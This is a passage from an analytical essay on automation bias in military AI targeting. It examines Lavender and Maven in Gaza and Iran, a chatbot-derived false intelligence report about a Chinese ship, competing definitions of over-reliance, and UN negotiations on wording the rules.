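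A related system, the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Washington Post quotes Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli army chief of staff, as saying that analysts could once produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the new system generated 100 a day. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and the military said AI had helped select many of them.

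Abraham's sources said Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, and found that 90% had links to Hamas. After that, the army approved Lavender's lists for general use. Officers no longer had to find out why the software had marked someone, or look at the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male.

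The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

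The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham quotes, given by the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said that his unit ranks the results and sets the threshold, and that people make the final decisions. Abraham's sources do not really dispute that people made the final decisions, but they say those people checked very little.

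Fortune (2024) points out that the investigation names none of its sources, and that it could not verify their claims. The Washington Post's investigation, published about 14 months into the war, supports several main points. It drew on more than a dozen people, three of whom described Lavender's scores. Two people said analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the military cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Some of the Post's sources may also have spoken to Abraham, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

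The Post, however, reports that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a target recommended by the Gospel or Lavender. Neither figure is an average, and both accounts could be true, because the 20 seconds was one officer's usual time before authorising a bombing, while the Post's range covers analysts' work on buildings as well as people.

### What the error rate was measured on

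The claim that Lavender was "90% accurate" means that 10% of the people it marked were misidentified, since the staff, according to the officers, sampled only people Lavender had already selected. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were mistakes. The figure cannot mean that Lavender wrongly marked 10% of all the people in Gaza who were not militants, because that would be more than 200,000 people, far more than the whole list.

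There are several reasons to doubt that it did. Sample size is the least important, since even 300 people would give a margin of error of only about 3.4 percentage points. The definition of a correct answer matters more. By Abraham's account, the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil administration, but B., a senior officer, took the result to mean that 90% belonged to the military wing.

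One source who worked with Lavender's data scientists said the scientists used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, says in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* that the true error rate could be much higher than 10%, depending on whom Israel classifies as a militant.

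B. also said that on days without enough targets, the army lowered the threshold and attacked people with lower scores, and that the system then began to produce police officers and civil defence staff. Suppose, for illustration, that the original threshold marks 20,000 people as militants and 90% of them are. A lower threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 60% are militants, so accuracy across the whole list falls to about 76%. An officer who still assumes 90% accuracy overestimates it by about 14 percentage points for the whole list and by 30 points for the added names.

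The war probably also made the scores less reliable. The Post's sources said people's scores could rise if they often changed their phone number or address, which many civilians had to do once they fled their homes. One of Abraham's sources said people in Gaza lose their phones or give them to friends and relatives. A sample from the second week of the war is therefore a poor guide to the list several months later.

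A strike could miss its target even when the identification was correct. Abraham reports that officers sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because they had not checked in real time. If the software correctly identified 90% of targets, and 90% of those people were at home when the bomb fell, only 81% of strikes would hit a militant.

Another aid could make a strike look safer for civilians than it was. A soldier told the Post that his unit estimated how full a district was by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast and dividing by the number of people thought to live there. A building with an estimated occupancy of 25% or less got a green light, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. The soldier said this method missed children without phones and phones that had no power. If only half the residents had a working phone, a district that was still half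 full would show as 25% occupied.

### Operator bias or command policy

Rosen thinks automation bias is "clearly at play" in Gaza, whether or not the report of 20-second reviews is accurate. But if Abraham's sources are right, a simpler explanation for the quick approvals is that commanders had told officers to work this way. The army had tested the software, knew its error rate and decided that junior suspects did not justify more checking. One source said officers went ahead without being sure about a particular target because "you know that statistically it's fine". Another defended the policy by saying a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time.

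An officer who follows such a rule is using the software's output in place of careful checking, so the behaviour fits the wording of the process definition. But it is weak evidence of the officer's own judgement, because someone who privately doubted half of the names might have approved them just as quickly.

The rule probably reflected partly a choice about what deserved attention, and not only a lack of time. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If 100 of them were on duty at any time and did nothing else, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finished in about eight days. This estimate is rough because they also had buildings to vet.

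If commanders made that choice, they are the ones who may have relied on Lavender too much. Under the calibration definition, whether they did depends on how they weighed the harm. Two of Abraham's sources said the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender marked. The military says it assesses each strike individually and does not carry out strikes when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

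If a strike kills 15 bystanders and there is a 10% chance that the suspect is also a civilian, the expected number of civilian deaths is 15.1. A perfect version of Lavender would reduce that by only 0.1, so the permitted number of bystanders affects the civilian death toll far more than the software's mistakes about who is a militant. The mistakes still weaken the justification for the strike, because one such strike in ten kills 16 civilians and no militant. A commander who would accept 15 civilian deaths to kill a confirmed militant should accept no more than 13.5 when the identification is only 90% certain. Keeping the limit at 15 would be over-reliance on the software, though modest compared with the scale of the harm.

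B. gave a different reason for trusting the software, saying he had more faith in a statistical mechanism "than a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He could be right, since grief and anger may well make people worse at judging who is a militant. But no one has published an accuracy rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender, so we can't compare them with the software's 90%.

If the military's directives required an independent examination of every target, as the military says, then officers who approved strikes after 20 seconds were breaking the rules, which would be better evidence of operator bias than anything in Abraham's account. The Post's evidence of operator bias is mixed. Commanders chose to cut the number of confirming sources from two to one, but the troops who attacked without any confirmation may have trusted the software more than their orders allowed.

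Some senior commanders may not have known that they were relying on software. Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one was not sure that even the reports' writers knew. Commanders who do not know the source cannot favour a machine over a person, so the comparative definition does not apply to them. They can still rely on the machine too much, because they cannot allow for its weaknesses. For example, an internal audit had found that one language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer, but commanders could use that finding only if they knew which reports the tool had shaped. The participants in *Black Box Warfare* knew whether each proposal came from AI or from analysts, so their reluctance to approve the AI's proposals may not carry over to such commanders.

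Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that systems presented as mere aids can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. That could happen through automation bias or through policy, and the remedies differ. Training officers to question the software would achieve little if their commanders had told them not to spend time doing so.

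### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a project to recognise objects in images. According to Defense One (2026), it now cross-references public information with military databases to propose targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage after a strike. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the version used against Iran, built by the software company Palantir, ran Anthropic's language model Claude and helped to generate and prioritise targets.

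The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Military Times, Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but the rate doesn't measure how long each review took, because US Central Command had reviewed targets before the operation, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The figures also don't include how many of the targets hit Maven had proposed. The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said humans always make the final decision on targets.

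On that first day, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, reports that it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary US investigation found American forces responsible.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from people who spoke to the press. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which did not show a school on the site. According to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times report, the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and it is unclear whether anyone used an optional vetting step. When Military Times reported on the inquiries, officials had not yet said whether a human had verified the target.

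Keating writes that outdated data fed into Maven was the likely cause, and that over-reliance on AI-synthesised intelligence may have led to civilian deaths in Iran. Both could be true. Software that accurately passes on an outdated record has not malfunctioned, but people who act on that record without checking it may still have relied on the software too much. Keating also reports, citing Bloomberg, that Palantir later changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This would help with outdated data, but it is not an admission that the software caused the error.

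Whether the strike involved automation bias depends on unpublished facts. If the building was already on an old target list, planners without any AI could have made the same mistake. If Maven proposed it and reviewers approved it without opening a file that contained the note, they made a commission error and showed automation bias by the process definition. Or they may have checked the proposal against the same outdated database and found that it matched, a check similar in its uninformativeness to the one the Patriot crew had before shooting down the Tornado.

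A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip the optional vetting step on the first day of a campaign. If someone did skip it, the decision may have come from a commander in a hurry rather than an operator who trusted Maven.

One known mistake among more than 1,000 targets does not mean that the process was 99.9% accurate. The deaths of so many children made this mistake impossible to overlook, but journalists might never hear of a strike on an empty warehouse that an old record listed as an arms depot.

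### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported a case in which the error came from a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN based the story on four anonymous sources, and the many later articles repeat its account without adding independent evidence.

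Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) attributes the report to an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the finding as a standard report, and sent it up the chain of command.

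Commanders believed the intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air, according to passages of CNN's story reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation and the ship sailed on. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

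Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, who accepted a wrong answer about a document they could presumably have read themselves. But Keating notes that CNN's report does not establish exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. CNN also could not learn what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to judge how easy the error was to spot. Mistaking an industrial pump for a centrifuge part would be more forgivable than mistaking furniture for one. Still, very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so the analyst had reason to be suspicious however accurate the chatbot generally was.

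The commanders' mistake, by contrast, was probably to trust an analyst without knowing that the analyst had relied on a chatbot, since the report looked like any other. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident while knowing less about where their information came from.

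Preparing to board the ship was not necessarily over-reliance, because commanders may sensibly get aircraft and boarding teams ready on an unconfirmed warning if they check it before acting, and someone did check. It is unclear from the published accounts whether that check was a routine step before any boarding or the result of one official's suspicion, and the difference matters a great deal. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and that the armed services had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

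### The missing records

Two days before CNN published its story, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Summers goes further and argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight if they target at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree in advance which judgements people must make, including whether a lawful strike is wise.

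Armed forces could measure how much protection human approval gives. The table lists the records they would need and what the public has instead.

| Record | Gaza | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | About 37,000 people marked at the peak; no figure for how many officers approved | More than 1,000 targets hit in a day; no count of Maven's proposals or rejections |
| Review times | One officer's 20 seconds; a range of three minutes to five hours | None |
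| How often reviewers overruled the software | None | None |
| Later checks of accuracy | One reported sample of several hundred people, taken before general use; no published check of completed strikes | Preliminary findings on Minab, known only through the press |

Even the Gaza figures come from press interviews, not published records. Human Rights Watch sent the Israeli military detailed questions about its digital tools in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published *Gaza* that year. For the ship incident, the missing figures are how many intelligence reports analysts write with AI and how many of those turn out to be wrong.

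No single measure would be enough to show whether reviewers are catching the software's mistakes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 900 of them genuine, and reviewers reject 50. If all 50 are mistakes by the software, the genuine share of approved targets rises from 90% to about 95%. If reviewers reject 50 at random, it stays at about 90%. The acceptance rate is 95% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a later check of accuracy.

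Armed forces could also give a random sample of proposals to a second team that sees the raw intelligence but not the software's recommendation. This would measure unaided accuracy, h, which is missing from every case in Gaza and Iran. The second team would need better evidence than the first reviewers had, or at least a later look at what was on the site, because both teams would make the same mistakes if they relied on the same outdated database.

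Investigators would need both the written orders and the operators' decisions to distinguish operator bias from command policy. An operator who approved a target in 20 seconds was skipping part of the check if the orders required a full one, but was following orders if they required only confirmation that the target was male. Some of these logs may already exist. The Post reports that an Israeli analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, and software of that kind can usually record whether anyone did.

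## How the choice of definition changes the findings

Two investigators with complete records could still disagree about whether an operator relied too much on software if they used different definitions. *What is Human in Judgment?*, the West Point study, contains all four definitions. The researchers describe automation bias both as monitoring a system less than its accuracy warrants (the calibration definition) and as a shortcut that replaces careful checking (the process definition). Their main analysis counts switches to a wrong answer (the outcome definition). Elsewhere they infer "an overall bias towards automation" from slightly more switching after AI advice than after human advice (the comparative definition), but the difference was not statistically significant in either group.

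The table below compares the main cases. It omits the strike on the school in Minab because almost every entry for it would be "unknown".

| Who decided | How often the aid was right | What they knew about it | Own accuracy without it | Measure | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Skitka's flight simulator | 94% of directives | It could fail; the gauges could not | 84% | Missed events; wrong directives followed | Automation bias |
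| Public in nine countries | About 50% | "Extensively tested" or still in testing | 53% in practice | Switching in all trials with advice | Most bias among people with a little AI background |
| West Point cadets | About 50% | The same | 77% in practice | Switches to a wrong answer | Less bias than the public |
| Students in the drone simulation | 50% | It could make mistakes | 72% | Switching when the robot disagreed | Overtrust |
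| Australian trainee officers | 50% of labels | Labels could be wrong | 78% (clear), 67% (blurred) | Accuracy with right, wrong and no labels | No significant effect |
| Israeli personnel in the strike experiments | Unknown | That it was AI; later, source data too | Unknown | Approval of AI and human proposals | Aversion to AI |
| Document reviewers at Sandia | 67% of suggestions | Unknown | Unknown (secret) | Accuracy with right, wrong and no suggestions | Some wrong suggestions followed |
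| Patriot crews, 2003 | 9 of 11 engagements; other alarms unknown | The Army taught them to trust it | Unknown | Accident inquiries | Too much trust |
| Crew of the Vincennes, 1988 | Right about height and speed; general rate unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Accident inquiry | Bias against automation, according to CSET |
| Israeli officers using Lavender | 90% in one reported sample | Reportedly, that figure | Unknown | Press interviews | Automation bias, according to Rosen |
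| Analyst in the Chinese ship incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Press reports | Probable automation bias, according to Keating |

People's own accuracy is unknown in six of the 11 cases, including all four real operations, so no one can calculate whether the people or the software were more accurate in those cases.

The next table applies the four definitions to the same cases. "Not tested" means that no one compared the software with a human adviser.

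| Case | Process: did they skip an available check? | Outcome: did they follow wrong advice? | Calibration: did they rely on it too much? | Comparative: did they favour the machine over a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's students | Yes, with correct gauges in view | Yes, 65% of wrong directives | Yes, given the gauges | Not tested |
| Public, aircraft task | Unknown | Yes, about 18% of wrong advice (young adults) | Yes by true reliability; no if they assumed 80% | No consistent preference |
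| Cadets, aircraft task | Unknown | Yes, about 8% of wrong advice | Yes by true reliability; otherwise depends on what they assumed | No |
| Drone students | No, there was nothing left to check | Yes, they gave up about 53% of right answers | Yes by true reliability; perhaps no by what they expected | Not tested |
| Australian trainees | No clear sign | Hardly | No | Not tested |
| Israeli personnel | Unknown | No right answers to score | Unknown | No, the reverse |
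| Document reviewers | Unknown | Yes, with one of two programs | Unknown | Not tested |
| Patriot crew, Tornado | Doubtful, with little else to check | Yes | Depends on costs and on unrecorded false alarms | Unknown |
| Vincennes | Partly, over one IFF reply | Yes for the IFF reply; no for the height | Too little use of the height data | No, an officer trusted a colleague over his console |
| Lavender | Yes, if the officers' accounts are right | Probably, but no count exists | Depends on costs | Unknown |
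| Chinese ship | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these experiments answers all four questions. Skitka's is the clearest case because every definition it could test gives the same answer. The drone students' decisions can be classed as anything from no automation bias to severe over-reliance, depending on the definition.

### Overtrust in one experiment, no bias in another

Holbrook and colleagues found that people overtrusted a robot when deciding whether to kill. Shereshevsky and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias when Israeli personnel decided whether to approve strikes. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments tested different things. In the drone simulation, people followed a robot that was less accurate than they were, and no human gave them advice. In the Israeli experiments, people approved fewer proposals from AI than from human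 analysts, and no one scored the proposals as right or wrong.

The same people could both over-rely on an algorithm and show algorithm aversion. Suppose the drone students, who switched in 58% of their disagreements with the robot, had also worked with a human adviser who gave random opinions, and had switched in 70% of their disagreements with the human. They would have relied on the robot far too much, because they were more accurate without it, but would also have shown algorithm aversion, because they followed the human more.

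For the same reason, the Israeli result does not rule out rubber-stamping. Officers who approve fewer of the AI's proposals than of the analysts' could still approve almost everything from both.

The two findings would conflict only if the Israeli personnel had judged targets with known answers and had relied on the AI no more than its accuracy warranted. Even then, the difference might come from the tasks, since the Israeli personnel had some intelligence to weigh and the drone students had only a fading memory to go on.

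### The choices behind a verdict

Whether people seem to over-rely on an aid depends largely on what researchers compare them with. The students in Skitka's study did better with the aid than without it, so using it was a good decision. They scored 88.67 out of 100, almost the same as the 88 they would have got by copying the aid every time. But a student who had read the gauges carefully could have scored close to 100. The finding of automation bias comes from the 12 events on which the aid failed.

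Similar behaviour can look very different depending on which trials are counted. The drone students switched in 58% of the trials in which the robot disagreed with them, while the public in the nine-country aircraft survey switched in 23% of all trials, including those in which the adviser agreed. The drone students almost never changed an answer that the robot had confirmed, so their rate across all trials was about 30%. Using all trials for both groups reduces the gap between them from 35 percentage points to seven.

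Researchers also have to choose whether to judge reliance against an aid's true reliability or the reliability that users had reason to expect. The West Point cadets were more willing to follow an extensively tested adviser, which was sensible given what they knew, but not given that its advice was right only half the time. True reliability is the better standard for judging an army's decision to field a system, but it is fairer to judge the soldiers who used it by what they knew.

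The same behaviour may or may not count as over-reliance, depending on how bad each type of error is judged to be. Anyone who calls the Patriot crews' reliance excessive on the basis of their 11 engagements is assuming, even if implicitly, that shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through.

Finally, a finding of over-reliance depends on whether the definition applies to one operator or the whole organisation. An officer who approved a Lavender target in 20 seconds may have been careless or following orders. The West Point researchers think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. Such quick reviews would still be compatible with that explanation, because commanders who accept a known error rate may also allow very little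 time for review.

If standing procedures required personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the West Point researchers would attribute the result to senior leaders' decisions, not to automation bias. They also object that critics often blame the software for human error. Their distinction is useful, but it implies that an army could eliminate automation bias by ordering everyone to accept the software's advice. Dorsey and Bo take a wider view, in which cognitive bias is one of several things that distort human oversight, along with system error and speed.

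### The case for each definition

Under the process definition, accepting a proposal without checking it counts as over-reliance even if the proposal is correct. Suppose two officers each review 20 proposals from software that is right 95% of the time. The first opens the intelligence file every time, and the second never does. If errors are independent, there is a 36% chance that all 20 proposals are correct. Both officers could then approve everything and have identical records. An army that counted only errors would have no reason to retrain the second officer until that officer approved a wrong proposal.

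Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. That view fits the process definition best, because an officer who never examines the evidence has given up control even if every target is genuine. It is hard to decide how much checking is enough, and a missile crew may not have time to check.

Supporters of the outcome definition can reply that careless habits kill people only when they lead to wrong strikes. Outsiders can also apply this definition more easily, since they may learn what a missile hit but rarely what an officer looked at beforehand. But the definition can make a good aid look dangerous. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who report that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

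This result, which the West Point researchers call a paradox, is roughly what one would expect from people who rely on an aid sensibly. They have more reason to follow an accurate aid every time, including the few times it is wrong.

A count of wrong decisions is more informative when researchers compare it with decisions made without the aid. On clear footage, the Australian trainees' error rate was 24% with wrong labels, only slightly above the 22% with no labels.

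Only the calibration definition gives a standard for what the person should have done, and it applies equally to relying on an aid too much and too little. This matters because observers may not judge the two mistakes alike. The West Point researchers cite psychological studies in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were equally bad. A soldier who ignores a correct warning may therefore attract less criticism than one who follows a false alarm. However, the calibration definition requires figures from real operations, and armed forces have published almost none.

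Researchers can apply the comparative definition without knowing the right answers, and it gives them the best way to find out whether automation itself is the problem. If officers approve bad proposals from human analysts as readily as bad proposals from software, replacing the software with analysts would not make the officers more careful. But the definition treats trust in people as the standard, and officers may trust their colleagues too much.

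### What the rules ask of states

Governments have begun to write automation bias into international texts without specifying which definition they mean. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to be trained to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make informed judgements and mitigate the risk of automation bias. The clause does not define automation bias, but its emphasis on understanding a system's limits fits the calibration definition best, since people who know how reliable a system is can adjust how much they rely on it.

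The United Nations text comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In May 2025 its provisional draft called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. By 18 December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) instead called for states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It does not define the term either. Dropping "detect" made the lack of a definition easier to overlook, because a state must decide what counts as automation bias before it can detect it.

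The December text also covers few of the systems in the tables above. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify, but Lavender and Maven would not if people approve each target, as the Israeli and American militaries say they do. The clause could still apply to a commander who sets an autonomous weapon's targets or decides to activate it, but researchers have mostly studied people who receive advice case by case. Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons to decision aids. The Political Declaration already covers decision aids in principle, because it refers to military AI capabilities in general.

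### Disputes over the wording

In September 2026, the expert group debated the clause again. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the United States calling automation bias "fundamentally a challenge for personnel". The American delegate wanted to move it into a paragraph on responsibility and accountability, and the British delegate supported this, according to the United Nations transcript of a later sitting.

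This would place responsibility largely on operators, but software design, missing equipment and doctrine also contributed to the Patriot accidents. The move might still allow for better design, since the December version of that paragraph asks states to provide understandable interfaces as well as guidance and training.

The United States also suggested limiting the clause to automation bias that may increase the risk of harm to civilians and civilian objects. The two Patriot shootdowns killed three military aircrew and no civilians. Under the American wording, a state could argue that it need not address such errors, although the same misclassification could endanger an airliner.

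Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should", arguing that mitigating bias is one of the precautions states are obliged to take in attack or defence. Turkey was content with "should" and "as much as possible", because it regards mitigation as a continuing technical effort that cannot guarantee results. The day before the talks were due to end, delegates were still discussing whether to qualify the duty at all. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain and Switzerland objected that "feasible" could weaken the clause, and the chair then agreed to remove the word, but the rest of the paragraph remained unsettled.

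UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a final report from the group, but a binding rule is still some way off. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states at a review conference in November agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left its legal status open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

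### Four ways to comply

A rule that says only what states "should" do can be adopted without defining over-reliance. If Ukraine's "must" were adopted instead, someone would have to judge whether a state had broken the rule, and the evidence required would depend on the definition.

| Definition | What a state would have to show | How it could comply without improving decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Records that operators examined the evidence before deciding | Require a click that opens a file nobody reads |
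| Outcome | Operators rarely accept wrong advice that testers have planted | Tell operators to reject any advice they disagree with |
| Calibration | Operators rely on the system about as much as its reliability, their own accuracy and the costs of error warrant | Choose a cost ratio that justifies what operators already do |
| Comparative | Operators treat identical proposals from AI and people alike | Let operators approve both without scrutiny |

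The loophole in the outcome definition could let an army comply while making more mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft, the army could reduce the 75 cases of following wrong advice to zero by forbidding operators to change their first answers, but correct answers would then fall from 900 to 750.

Under the comparative definition, the Israeli military could cite the strike experiments as evidence that its personnel do not favour AI. The experiments would be of little use to it under the other three definitions, because they do not show whether participants checked the intelligence carefully or approved the right targets.

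A delegate from Utrecht University suggested during the September talks that states keep operational logs so they can review how autonomous weapons functioned. These logs would help establish reliability. To apply the process definition, investigators would also need to know what the operator had looked at and for how long.

Drafters could apply different definitions to operators and to the armed forces as a whole. The process definition suits operators, who can decide whether to open a file but have little influence over how reliable the software is. The calibration definition suits the armed forces, because commanders can test the software, state how they weigh the two kinds of error, and decide how much time a reviewer gets. Under such a rule, if an officer followed an order to approve targets in 20 seconds, commanders would also have to explain their decisions.
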